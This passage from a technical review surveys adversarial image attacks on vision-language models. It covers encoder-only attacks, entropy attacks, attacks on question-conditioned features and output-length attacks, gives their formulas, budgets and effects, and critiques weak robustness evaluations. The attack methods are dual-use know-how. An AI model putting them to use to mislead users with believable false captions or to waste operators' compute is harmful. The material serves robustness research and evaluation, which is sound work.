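| TextVQA (VQA accuracy, %) | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| VQAv2 (VQA accuracy, %) | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |

Mei and colleagues' headline result for question answering, 75.7%, comes from TextVQA, whose questions are about text in the image. On VQAv2, the models lost less than half of their accuracy. Mei and colleagues suggest that a model attends less to the image when it answers a question. In LLaVA-1.5, average attention from the answer to the image tokens was 0.08 for VQAv2 and 0.10 for captions, while attention to the user's instruction was 0.47 and 0.35. The difference for the image tokens is small, and the language prior is at least as good an explanation, since a model without useful visual information can still guess many yes-or-no answers but can hardly guess what a shop sign says.

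VEAttack takes little compute because it never runs the language model. On the full COCO test, it took 5.3 hours with 50 steps at 8/255. Mei and colleagues report an eightfold saving over what they call an ensemble attack, which targets the answer loss with several reference answers and would take an estimated 41.9 hours. With 100 steps at 4/255, VEAttack took 8.5 hours, about a fifth of that estimate. The ensemble attack was stronger, however, and brought TextVQA accuracy down to zero, while the 50-step VEAttack left 9.4%. An attacker who knows only the encoder thus loses little on captions but more on questions. Ten steps of VEAttack were enough to remove 84.4% of the score.

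Attacking the language model as well made little difference to the attack's effectiveness. When Mei and colleagues also pushed the language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes in its intermediate layers, away from their clean values, the CIDEr score at 4/255 rose from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO and fell from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k. The COCO run took more than three hours instead of 52 minutes. *LAMP* (2026) also pushes hidden states apart in every layer of the language model, but to learn universal perturbations for prompts with several images.

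All three models in the main tests use CLIP. The evidence for other encoders is thinner but points the same way. With a budget of 16/255, Mei and colleagues attacked the encoder of Qwen-VL, an early model in Alibaba's series, and its COCO CIDEr fell from about 138 to 19.3. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* covers four later models, in which the encoder makes up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. After 50 steps with a budget of 0.05, or nearly 13/255, the untargeted attack succeeded on these shares of ImageNet photographs:

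| Model | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

For the targeted attack, the researchers moved the features towards those of a second, randomly chosen photograph. Phi-3.5-Vision almost never described the second photograph, but it was nearly as easy to stop it from describing the first as it was with the other models. The untargeted rates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used a small language model to judge whether the captions before and after the attack described the same content, and it could have counted a shift of emphasis as a success. Even so, the rates weaken the idea that newer encoders resist such attacks, at least for perturbations of this size.

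### Breaking up groups of tokens

*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) predates VEAttack and attacks the encoder in a more elaborate way. Its method, VT-Attack, sums three losses. The feature loss moves each patch token away from its clean value, much as VEAttack does. The relation loss targets groups of tokens. Patches that show the same object tend to have similar tokens, and if all the tokens of a dog shift together, the language model may still group them as one object. VT-Attack therefore sorts the clean tokens into clusters and pushes each altered token away from the centre of its original cluster. The semantic loss reduces the similarity between the class token and a caption, so it requires a caption and CLIP's text encoder.

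They ran 1,000 steps at 8/255 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used CLIP itself to score how well the captions fit the original images. LLaVA's captions scored 31.94 on clean images and 31.65 with slight random noise. The semantic loss alone reduced the score to 22.81, the feature loss to 20.83 and the relation loss to 20.58. Combining all three gave 20.33, only slightly lower than the relation loss alone. The semantic loss also works through the class token, so its weaker result fits Mei and colleagues' finding.

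The clearest advantage over the answer-loss attack appeared when Wang and colleagues changed the prompt. They tested Otter, a model that uses CLIP, and judged its replies by hand:

| Alteration | Captions | General questions | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight random noise | 8.9% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Attack on the answer loss | 81.2% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| VT-Attack | 91.4% | 71.5% | 82.8% |

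The figures are shares of wrong replies. Outside captioning, the attack on the answer loss hardly did better than noise.

In Mei and colleagues' comparison at 4/255, VEAttack was stronger on captions, reducing average COCO CIDEr to 5.8, compared with 18.0 for VT-Attack. VT-Attack was stronger on VQAv2, where it reduced accuracy to 26.5%, compared with 36.3% for VEAttack. VT-Attack had ten times as many steps, but its measure of difference may also have helped. It uses squared distance or Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Kullback–Leibler divergence also beat cosine similarity on VQAv2 when Mei and colleagues tested different measures.

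### Errors on questions the attacker has not seen

In some models the question influences the image features before they reach the language model. In InstructBLIP, a connecting network called a Q-Former reads the question and condenses 257 image vectors into 32. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) attacks the output of this network. The attack requires a question, but the attacker cannot know what the user will ask, so *QAVA* draws questions at random from the VQAv2 collection, without regard to the picture. For each question, it uses PGD to increase the squared difference between the 32 vectors for the clean image and those for the altered image.

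They took 32 images with 50 questions each and ran 20 steps at 8/255. The scores are InstructBLIP's average VQA accuracy on all 50 questions:

| What the attacker raises | Questions used in the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | none | 78.00% |
| Answer loss | 1 of the 50 | 57.07% |
| Answer loss | all 50 | 42.41% |
| Answer loss | 25 random ones | 54.53% |
| Difference in Q-Former output (QAVA) | 10 random ones | 44.85% |

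QAVA did almost as much damage as an attacker who knew every question in advance. It took 387 seconds instead of 7,788 and used 6.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 32.6. The altered images also made captions much worse, although the attack had not involved captioning. On a larger set of images, QAVA lowered the CIDEr captioning score from 160.5 to 16.9, while using the answer loss on random questions lowered it to 71.4.

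Zhang and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why irrelevant questions work, but their results suggest that the questions hardly matter. Accuracy under attack was 45.70% with one random question and 44.07% with 25, and results varied by about one point between runs. Perhaps the Q-Former extracts much the same information from an image whatever the question, so destroying that information for one question destroys it for most.

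On two of the four versions of BLIP-2 that Zhang and colleagues tested, however, raising the answer loss on 25 random questions did more damage than QAVA.

The breakdown by question type also helps explain why VQAv2 scores stay relatively high under attack. With QAVA, accuracy fell from 94.29% to 73.83% on yes-or-no questions and from 66.98% to 22.11% on open questions. Blind guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so some of the accuracy that remains after an attack probably doesn't depend on the image.

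### Raising the entropy of the next token

A model with disrupted features also becomes less sure of its words. Wang and colleagues measured this by perplexity, a figure that corresponds to the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing. VT-Attack raised it from 1.7 to 4.5 for LLaVA's captions, though only from 2.4 to 3.0 for BLIP-2's. In their case the uncertainty was a side effect, but an attacker can also aim at it directly, by maximising the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

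$$H(p) = -\sum_{w} p(w)\log p(w).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log k$, when all $k$ tokens share it equally. The attacker needs no reference answer, because the formula treats all tokens alike. But the probabilities come from the language model, so the attacker again needs all of the weights and loses VEAttack's efficiency.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2026), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, altered a screenshot of the BBC's home page with 50 steps of PGD to make models more uncertain about the first token of their answer. They maximised the entropy of the prediction for that token, averaged over four open models, two from the Qwen series and two versions of LLaVA. They calculated the entropy over only the 50 most likely tokens. Using the whole vocabulary made the optimisation unstable, and using only five tokens made the images transfer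 less well to other models.

On the clean screenshot, entropy was below 0.6 for every model. A budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) multiplied it by 2.3 on average in the best setting, and an unlimited budget multiplied it by about 5. Fifty equally likely tokens would have an entropy of 3.9, so at the small budget the models were still far from choosing at random. In these tests, answers that broke down into repetition had the highest entropies, while confident false descriptions had smaller increases.

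Raising the entropy and raising the loss can lead to very different outputs. Suppose a model is captioning a photograph of a red bus and has four candidates for the colour. With invented probabilities, the two attacks might end like this:

| | red | crimson | yellow | blue | Loss on "red" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| After a loss attack | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.17 |
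| After an entropy attack | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.27 | 1.38 |

After the loss attack, the model is wrong and more confident than before. The entropy attack raises the model's uncertainty almost to the maximum, but the model still outputs "red" if it always selects the most likely token. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it outputs "yellow" or "blue" about half of the time. The effect of an entropy attack therefore depends more on how the model selects tokens. The damage can also spread further, because every later token builds on a nearly random choice.

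### A few uncertain tokens

Many words in a sentence are predictable from the words before them. After "a herd", the next token is almost certainly "of", whatever the picture shows, but many tokens could follow "of". In *Few Tokens Matter*, He, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that the roughly 20% of tokens with high entropy have a disproportionate effect on the rest of the output. Concentrating the attack on these positions changed the meaning of the output about as much as raising entropy everywhere. Many of the same tokens were uncertain in models with different designs, so the team collected these tokens in a reusable bank. The resulting attack succeeded in 93% to 95% of cases on three open models.

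The revised version of the paper, *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025), makes some more modest claims. The first version credited the method with "substantially smaller budgets", while the revision says only that it optimises fewer positions in the output. The paper also reports that many wrong outputs were harmful, though the attack did not aim for that. In the first version, He and colleagues reported that selective attacks turned 35% to 49% of benign outputs into harmful ones. The revision gives 20% to 31% for such attacks and 30.2% to 38.6% for the variant that uses the token bank.

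It remains unclear why an altered image should act mainly through uncertain tokens. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) supports the idea that answers go wrong at these tokens. In models that reason at length about images, hallucinations began overwhelmingly at high-entropy tokens that mark a change of direction in the reasoning. But *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that high entropy mostly reflects uncertainty about language. Removing the image changed the model's internal state less at high-entropy tokens than at tokens for shapes and positions.

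Both findings could be true. A token may depend only weakly on the image and still be easy to flip if several candidates are nearly tied. In that case, the attack exploits near-ties between tokens more than the model's reliance on the image. However, both studies examine long chains of reasoning, and a short caption has far fewer points where the output could go a different way. An experiment that attacked visually grounded tokens and uncertain tokens separately, with the same budget and number of positions, would show which matter more.

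## What the model says when the attacker chose no answer

Because an untargeted attack does not determine what the model writes, the results range from ordinary sentences about the wrong thing to gibberish.

### Kinds of wrong answers

Schlarmann and Hein published OpenFlamingo's captions for the same photographs at both of their perturbation budgets. Some of them read:

| Photograph | Caption at ε = 1/255 | Caption at ε = 4/255 |
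|---|---|---|
| Giraffes in a zoo | "A girl surfing in the sand" | "spider web", eight times in a row |
| Japanese food | "Serena Williams and her husband, Alexis Ohanian, at the inauguration" | "A young boy holding railroad tracks in front of a train" |
| A couple in a restaurant | "A model of a model railway station" | "Aiwan-e-Sadr (House of Wisdom) in Islamabad, Pakistan" |
| A banana | "A pug in an onion" | "Armadillo is riding armadillo" |

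At a perturbation size of 1/255, the model usually describes something else fluently. At 4/255, some captions are still fluent, while others are partly or entirely repetitive.

Some wrong answers are closer to the picture. In one example from Wang and colleagues, LLaVA captioned an unaltered photograph "a dog laying on the ground". After an attack on the answer loss, it wrote "a small puppy sitting on a fence", which has the right animal in the wrong place. After Wang and colleagues' own attack on the vision encoder, it wrote "a person holding a cellphone". Another photograph showed a dessert on a plate, and an attack on CLIP's match between image and caption changed the description to "a plate of food with ingredients", which is true but too vague to be useful. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the reply did not fit the facts, so the puppy and cellphone captions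 count equally.

Longer descriptions often mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text doesn't show how much of it is false. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025), which presents an attack that makes models add invented content to their descriptions, uses GPT-4 to judge each statement separately. GPT-4 receives a list of what each region of the image shows and marks each statement as correct, hallucinated or, for matters such as atmosphere, impossible to judge.

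An attacked model can also overlook objects that are in the picture. Mei and colleagues ran their encoder attack on POPE, a balanced set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. They measured F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model confirms. At 4/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 84.5 to 42.8, which they take as a sign of more hallucination. But even a model that answered "yes" to every question would score about 67. If at least half of the attacked model's "yes" answers were right, a score of 42.8 means that it confirmed at most 37% of the objects that were present and missed the rest, though it may also have invented others.

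There is less evidence about refusals. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines an availability failure as a harmless request that a model answers without an image but refuses with one, but it tested blank images and ordinary photographs, not adversarial images. Accuracy scores can also hide refusals. On VizWiz, a model that replies "unanswerable" may gain points, because that is often one of the human answers. Raising a model's uncertainty can instead weaken its safety behaviour, as in the harmful outputs that He and colleagues recorded.

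### Why the sentences stay fluent

The attack doesn't alter the language model, so the model can still produce grammatical text. Many words in a caption also depend little on the image. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) measured attention to the image in four open models from the LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families. Each model received a picture of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic problem, and had to begin its answer with "The fruit in the image is". Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit and was lower for the words leading up to it. Attention to the words already written grew as the answer went on, which helps to keep the text coherent.

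Gupta and colleagues then blocked information from flowing from the image to any later token. If they had blocked only the current token, earlier tokens could still have passed image information to it. Without the image, the models sometimes relied on the language prior and sometimes denied the visual content. The stronger models eventually recovered.

Blocking an image removes information, whereas an adversarial image supplies misleading information. But if models under attack still rely on the image for the noun and hardly at all for the frame of the sentence, the result would look much like Schlarmann and Hein's captions at 1/255. The frame would be right but the noun would be wrong, and the language model would then choose later words to fit that noun.

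Wang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the language model fills in much of the content. Several models gave similar answers when shown the same clean image but completely unrelated answers when shown its adversarial version. If the attack had made the image look like one particular other thing, the models should have agreed on what it was. Their disagreement suggests that the attack mostly destroyed usable information and that each model filled the gap in its own way.

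Output may not be fluent even when the language model is intact, as the "spider web" example shows. One possible reason is that the features leave the model with no clearly preferred next word, which would fit Hoscilowicz and Janicki's finding that repetitive answers had the highest entropy.

### Why the damage depends on the question

Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether attacking only the vision encoder could disable a whole vision-language model. They tested LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. For questions from VQAv2, they altered each photograph so that the encoder no longer matched it to a label for its main object, such as "a photo of a sheep". The other question sets had no such labels, so they instead used a one-sentence description that LLaVA had written.

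These are the results in percent for 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

| Task | LLaVA-1.5, clean | LLaVA-1.5, attacked | InstructBLIP, clean | InstructBLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption that identifies the photograph | 36.6 | 13.1 | 37.8 | 1.9 |
| Main object | 87.5 | 48.3 | 89.9 | 21.1 |
| VQAv2 | 78.4 | 64.4 | 76.1 | 56.3 |
| TextVQA | 62.1 | 51.4 | 35.2 | 27.0 |
| ScienceQA | 71.6 | 68.8 | 45.1 | 40.7 |

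In the first task, the model writes a caption, and the score is how often the most similar human caption in the collection belongs to the same photograph. InstructBLIP almost completely lost the ability to write matching captions but kept most of its accuracy on questions. Performance fell least on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, because the text alone is often enough to answer them.

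Cui and colleagues also propose that an attack does less harm when the question is not about the attacked object. In one of their examples, LLaVA gave wrong answers about two sheep but correctly answered questions about other parts of the scene. In another, it could still tell whether a photograph of a plane showed a sunset but got the plane's colour wrong. On VQAv2, accuracy fell most on questions such as "what animal" and "what color", and much less on questions that begin with "is", "has" or "can".

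The question types do not establish this explanation, however, because questions that begin with "is" or "can" usually have a yes-or-no answer, which a model can often guess. Some questions also contain clues. A model asked "Why is the cow laying down?" can infer that there is a cow, and "resting" is a good guess even without the picture. A better test would compare yes-or-no questions about the attacked object with those about other objects in the same image.

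The error rate also depends on the attack. When Wang and colleagues used Cui and colleagues' kind of attack on the model Otter, 85.1% of its captions were wrong, but only 28.9% of its answers to general questions were, such as whether there is a pen in the image. Wang and colleagues' own attack caused errors on most of the general questions too. Much of the protection that Cui and colleagues observed therefore seems to come from aiming the attack at one object or description.

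### Adding context and splitting the question

Cui and colleagues next tested whether text could make up for a damaged image. They had LLaVA write a general one-sentence description of each type of object, then added the description of the correct object to the question "What is the main object in this image?" They report that this shrank the accuracy drop for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP under PGD and APGD from about 60% to about 20%. With PGD at 8/255, BLIP-2's accuracy under attack was 28.6% without the description and 87.5% with it. InstructBLIP's rose from 21.1% to 66.9%, and LLaVA's from 48.3% to 73.6%.

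The added sentence described the right answer, so the models may have just repeated it. One result strongly suggests that BLIP-2 did. Cui and colleagues ran a much stronger attack, with a budget of 0.2 of the full pixel range (51/255). With the added sentence, BLIP-2 scored 98.4% under APGD, compared with 87.3% under the weaker attack and 97.7% on clean images. The stronger attack is very unlikely to have made the images easier to recognize. Cui and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP ignored the ruined image and took the answer from the text.

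In practice, nobody knows the correct object in advance, so Cui and colleagues took 20 candidate objects for each image, including the correct one, and asked LLaVA separately whether each was present. Each question included a description of the object, and they chose the object with the most confident "yes". Under PGD at 8/255, this raised accuracy from 48.3% with a single open question to 65.3% on COCO, and from 10.3% to 58.5% on ImageNet.

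Part of that gain came from making the task easier, because the model no longer had to find the name. On clean ImageNet photographs, splitting the question raised accuracy from 28.1% to 90.6%. The attack lowered accuracy on the split question by 32 percentage points, compared with 18 on the open question, though this was a smaller loss relative to the clean accuracy.

*PDA* (2026) splits questions without supplying the right answer. A language model that does not see the image rewrites the question in five ways and breaks each version into three simpler questions. The vision-language model answers all 15, and a majority vote over the five versions decides the final answer. On VQAv2, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy under PGD at 2/255 from 44.5% to 75.4%, compared with 86.2% on clean images without the defence. When the attacker optimised the image against many rewordings and splits, accuracy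 stayed between 70% and 74%. The altered images therefore still contained some correct information that the model missed when asked only the original question.

Longer reasoning helped less on VQAv2, where a version of LLaVA that reasons step by step reached only 51% under attack. *PDA* attributes this to the reasoning starting from the same corrupted visual evidence. That explanation does not hold for every task, because step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 25% to 53% on ImageNet-D, a set of generated images of objects. *PDA* reached 57% there by splitting the question.

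### Answers that hardly ever end

Some attackers choose a property of the output, its length, without choosing the content. A model stops writing when it selects a special end token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, alter the image to make that token less likely. If $p_i^{\text{end}}$ is the probability of ending at position $i$ of an output of $N$ tokens, part of their attack minimises

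$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, p_i^{\text{end}}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger after the kinds of token that often end an answer, such as punctuation. A second term keeps the language model's hidden states small, which Fu and colleagues found encourages repetition.

With outputs limited to 1,024 tokens, an attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average output on COCO photographs from 67 to 1,020 tokens, the time per image from 2.2 to 32.9 seconds, and the energy from 430 to 7,091 joules. Random noise had almost no effect. The attack was less effective on InternVL3-8B, which averaged 554 tokens. With a higher token limit, the attack produced outputs up to 367 times as long as normal. A standard setting that penalises repeated words did not shorten the attacked outputs, but lowering the token limit to 256 stopped them at 256 tokens.

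The attack in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has two stages. The attacker first trains a small language model to find a text that, when put in place of the image, makes the victim's language model write for as long as possible. The attacker then alters the photograph so that the vectors it is converted into resemble those of the text. The attack made outputs 121.90 times as long on BLIP-2, 87.19 times on InstructBLIP, 9.44 times on LLaVA and 6.48 times on Qwen2-VL. The ratios differ because the models' normal output lengths differ, from about eight tokens for BLIP-2 to about 158 for Qwen2-VL. Under attack, three of the four models reached the limit of 1,024 tokens on every image, and InstructBLIP did on nearly every one, so the ratios do not show that BLIP-2 was the most vulnerable.

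An attack that raises the loss on a correct answer is meant to cause an error, not to produce an output of any particular length. It may also cause repetition, but only as a side effect. A length attack is meant to make the output long, whether or not it is correct, so the model may begin with an accurate caption before it starts to loop. The main harm from a length attack is wasted computing time, slower service for other users and, where customers pay by the token, a larger bill.

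### Obvious failures and believable errors

A user who receives "spider web" eight times knows something has gone wrong, and can ask again or ignore the answer. "A girl surfing in the sand" gives no such warning. Schlarmann and Hein point out that people may trust a false answer because the model is generally reliable on unaltered images. Someone looking at the photograph would notice that it shows giraffes, but a blind user could not check, and a program that just passes the caption on would not catch the error. Even a sighted user who only glances at the picture might miss a small error, such as the puppy on the fence.

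The usual scores, such as CIDEr, do not measure how likely a reader is to believe a wrong caption. Gibberish gets a CIDEr score near zero, while a more believable caption with one wrong detail can keep much of its score. In Schlarmann and Hein's examples, the larger perturbation budget lowered the score further, but the smaller one produced more believable captions.

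## How much accuracy is lost, and why studies disagree

Published estimates of the accuracy lost vary widely. Schlarmann and Hein reduced OpenFlamingo's accuracy on OK-VQA from 34.72% to 1.92% by changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range. Two years later, in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos allowed changes eight times as large, and LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 8.4 percentage points. Both models use CLIP's vision encoder, so a more robust encoder cannot explain the smaller loss.

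The two results are logically compatible. If an attack lowers a model's accuracy to 79%, a better attack might lower it further, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy. A small loss can mean that the model is resistant or that the attack was weak, and readers can tell which only from the details of the experiment.

### A study with small losses

Fox and colleagues attacked two models whose weights they had, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 image-question pairs drawn at random from VQAv2. Llama 3.2 Vision passes image features to its language model through extra attention layers, as OpenFlamingo does. They used untargeted PGD with six budgets between 2/255 and 255/255, running five steps of about 0.5/255 each at the smallest budget and 30 steps of about 16/255 each at the largest. Both models ran in half precision, which stores each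 number in 16 bits instead of the usual 32.

These are the accuracies, in percent, at five of the six budgets, with the drop in brackets:

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 (7.0) | 36.2 (6.6) |
| 8/255 | 79.0 (8.4) | 33.0 (9.8) |
| 16/255 | 76.8 (10.6) | 36.2 (6.6) |
| 128/255 | 67.4 (20.0) | 37.4 (5.4) |
| 255/255 | 51.4 (36.0) | 31.4 (10.2) |

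Llama's largest drop, 10.4 points, came at 4/255. Its last figure has a separate clean score of 41.6% because the researchers had to repeat that run after an interruption. They conclude that Llama is more robust, since it never lost much more than ten points while LLaVA lost up to 36. They tentatively attribute this to Llama's attention layers and its far larger training set.

### The budget check

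There is a simple way to test that conclusion. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 may use every image that an attacker with 4/255 may use, and many more besides. If $A(\varepsilon)$ is the lowest accuracy that any attack can reach within the budget, then

$$A(\varepsilon_2) \le A(\varepsilon_1) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \varepsilon_2 \ge \varepsilon_1.$$

Llama's measured accuracy breaks this rule, rising from 32.4% at 4/255 to 36.2% at 16/255 and 37.4% at 128/255. Reusing the 4/255 images at the larger budgets would have lowered accuracy more. Llama's worst-case loss at 16/255 is therefore at least 10.4 points rather than the measured 6.6, about the same as LLaVA's loss of 10.6 points at that budget.

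Chance could explain some of this. The difference between 32.4% and 36.2% is 19 questions out of 500, and Fox and colleagues put their margin of error at three to four points. But Llama's clean accuracy was exactly 42.8% in every run except the repeated one, which suggests that the runs used the same questions. If so, the choice of questions can't explain why a larger budget caused fewer errors. An attack can also reach a higher loss without causing more errors, but an attacker who wants errors can still use the images from the smaller budget.

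Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) included this check in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, in a list of tests for defences of image classifiers. They wrote that an attack is probably flawed if its success rate ever falls as the budget grows. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes a defence, AI-Guardian, that failed the check. Every plot in one figure of the original AI-Guardian paper had points where a larger budget lowered the success rate. A new attack later reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

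A slightly higher score under a larger perturbation means little. When Malik and colleagues attacked one reference answer per question, LLaVA-1.5-7B's TextVQA score fell from 42.86% to 6.2% at 4/255 and 6.52% at 8/255. The two attacked scores differ by about a third of a point on 500 images.

Even at face value, the figures don't show Llama to be more robust at small budgets. At 8/255 it lost more points than LLaVA, despite starting from a lower clean accuracy. The drop was 23% of Llama's clean accuracy, compared with 10% of LLaVA's. The evidence for Llama's robustness comes mainly from the two largest budgets, at which an attacker can make a photograph unrecognisable.

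Llama's clean score on VQAv2 was also below the 75.2% that Meta reported. Fox and colleagues suspect that their prompt format, image preprocessing or generation settings caused the shortfall. They argue that this hardly affects the comparison, because they measure each model against its own clean score. That would be true if the fault didn't affect how Llama uses the image. But if it made Llama answer mostly from the question, altering the image would change few answers at any budget, and the drop in accuracy would stay roughly flat, as it did.

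### What an unlimited budget should do

With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, since a colour value of 0 can rise to 128 and one of 255 can fall to 128. Carlini and colleagues use this example to show that some published robustness figures are impossible, because no classifier can beat random guessing on images that are all the same grey. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any other picture, so a model asked about the colour of a bus might be shown a bus of a different colour. An attack without limits should therefore always succeed, and Carlini and colleagues take anything less as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly.

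LLaVA still scored 51.4% at 255/255. Guessable questions, lenient scoring and weak optimisation could each have contributed.

The language prior, which lets a model guess some answers from the question alone, helps explain why a weak attack on VQAv2 leaves much of the accuracy intact. It can't protect a model from a strong attack, which can push the model towards wrong answers as well as remove information from the image. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 from 74.5% to 2.9% at 2/255 and to 0.0% at 4/255, where the model got even the guessable questions wrong.

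Fox and colleagues scored answers more leniently than usual, although they call their measure standard VQA accuracy. The standard rule gives full marks only if at least three human answers match. Theirs requires only one match, and also accepts an answer that contains a human answer or is part of one. If nine people answered "yes" and one answered "no", an attack that flips the model's answer from "yes" to "no" lowers its score by two thirds of a point under the standard rule and not at all under theirs. As they describe their rule, even "I do not know" would count as correct whenever someone had answered "no", because "not" contains "no".

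The clean scores suggest how much the scoring rule matters. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 75.5% for LLaVA-1.5-13B on VQAv2, almost 12 points below the 87.4% in the study with the lenient rule. A sample of 500 questions is unlikely to produce a difference of that size by chance.

Weak optimisation is probably the largest factor, but it's hard to say exactly what went wrong. The attack used few steps, but Zhang and colleagues lowered InstructBLIP's score by about 36 points with only 20 steps at 8/255. Half precision and a single reference answer don't seem to be enough to explain the weakness either. Malik and colleagues had both restrictions at 8/255, though they used 100 steps of APGD, and lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 49 points.

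The choice of loss may also explain why the attack was weak. Fox and colleagues do not say which answer's loss their attack increased, and their formula includes the image, the question and the model's weights but no answer. If they used a human answer, or the model's own answer to the clean image, the attack should have worked much better than it did. If their code also included the question's words in the loss, part of the gradient would have served to make the question less likely, which need not change the answer.

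LLaVA's results are also odd, because it lost 7.0 points at 2/255 but only 1.4 more when the budget was four times as large. A small difference in how the code handled clean and altered images could produce a nearly constant loss like this. Running unaltered images through the attack code would have shown whether it did.

### Measuring what the model can guess

If a model can guess half of the answers, an attack that makes the image useless will appear to do only half of the possible damage. To correct for this, researchers can ask the same questions without a useful image and score the answers by the same rule. With that question-only score, they can calculate how much of the accuracy that came from the image the attack removed:

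$$\text{share lost} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{question only}}}.$$

If a model scores 80% on clean images, 45% without images and 50% under attack, it has lost 30 points, or 38% of its clean accuracy. But the images contributed only 35 points, so the attack removed 86% of their contribution. That share can exceed 100%, since a misleading image can be worse than none. A model that scores zero under attack, as LLaVA-1.5-7B did, would almost certainly do better without the image.

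Correcting for guessing matters most when researchers compare tasks. For example, VEAttack removed nearly all of the caption score but less than half of the accuracy on VQAv2. The two figures would probably be closer if both excluded what a model can get right by guessing.

A baseline that gives the model no image can make its language prior look weaker than it is, because the model may reply that it can't see an image. Using a grey square or a photograph from another question partly avoids this problem, though the wrong photograph may also mislead the model. The safest course is to report both the baseline score and which version was used. Fox and colleagues report no such baseline for either model, so it remains unclear how much of Llama's 42.8% depended on the photographs.

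### The worst case for each question

Different attacks break different questions. Suppose that one attack makes a model fail on the first two of four questions and another makes it fail on the last two. Each leaves an accuracy of 50%. An attacker who can try both will use whichever works on the question at hand, and the model then gets nothing right. If $s_i(a)$ is the model's score on question $i$ under attack $a$, the figure that matters is

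$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a} s_i(a),$$

which takes the worst result for each question before averaging. Carlini and colleagues recommend it over the average score under the single best attack, which is 50% in this example. It also makes comparisons fairer, because it avoids results in which one model resists attack X better and another resists attack Y better.

The ensemble attack of Schlarmann and colleagues, which tries several reference answers in turn, applies this principle to vision-language models. It drops a question once the model's score on it reaches zero, so only the remaining questions need the slower runs at full 32-bit precision. Those runs start from the altered image that lowered the score most.

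The targeted runs towards "Maybe" and "Word" serve the same purpose. Carlini and colleagues point out that a targeted attack sometimes beats an untargeted one in practice, although in theory it never should. The two searches take different routes through the space of images, so when one gets stuck, the other may not.

When Malik and colleagues used the ensemble on LLaVA-1.5-7B in 2026, the collapse on VQAv2 recurred on three other sets of questions. These are the accuracies at 8/255:

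| Dataset | Clean images | One reference answer | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 75.46% | 26.34% | 0% |
| OK-VQA | 56.32% | 8.12% | 0% |
| VizWiz | 43.55% | 8.94% | 0% |
| TextVQA | 42.86% | 6.52% | 0% |

The model and the budget were the same for both attacks, so the accuracy that remained under the simpler attack was due to the weakness of that attack. The choice of attack can also change whether a defence appears to work. An earlier study, which used the simpler attack, found that changes to the prompt, such as a warning that the image might be adversarial, made unprotected models more robust. Malik and colleagues used the ensemble and found only marginal gains.

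Keeping the worst of several results can exaggerate the effect of an attack. A model that samples its words at random will sometimes answer wrongly by chance, and the more attempts a study makes, the more often it will count such an error as a success for the attack. The model should therefore always choose its most likely word during the test, or answer each final image several times.

### Steps, starting points and noise

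An attack that stops before it converges provides little information about the model. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises. For image classifiers with a budget of 8/255, attacks that use the model's weights usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Carlini and colleagues add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so there is little reason to stop early. By this standard, 5 to 30 steps are too few unless a longer run gives the same result. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing resources kept them from fully exploring the number and size of steps.

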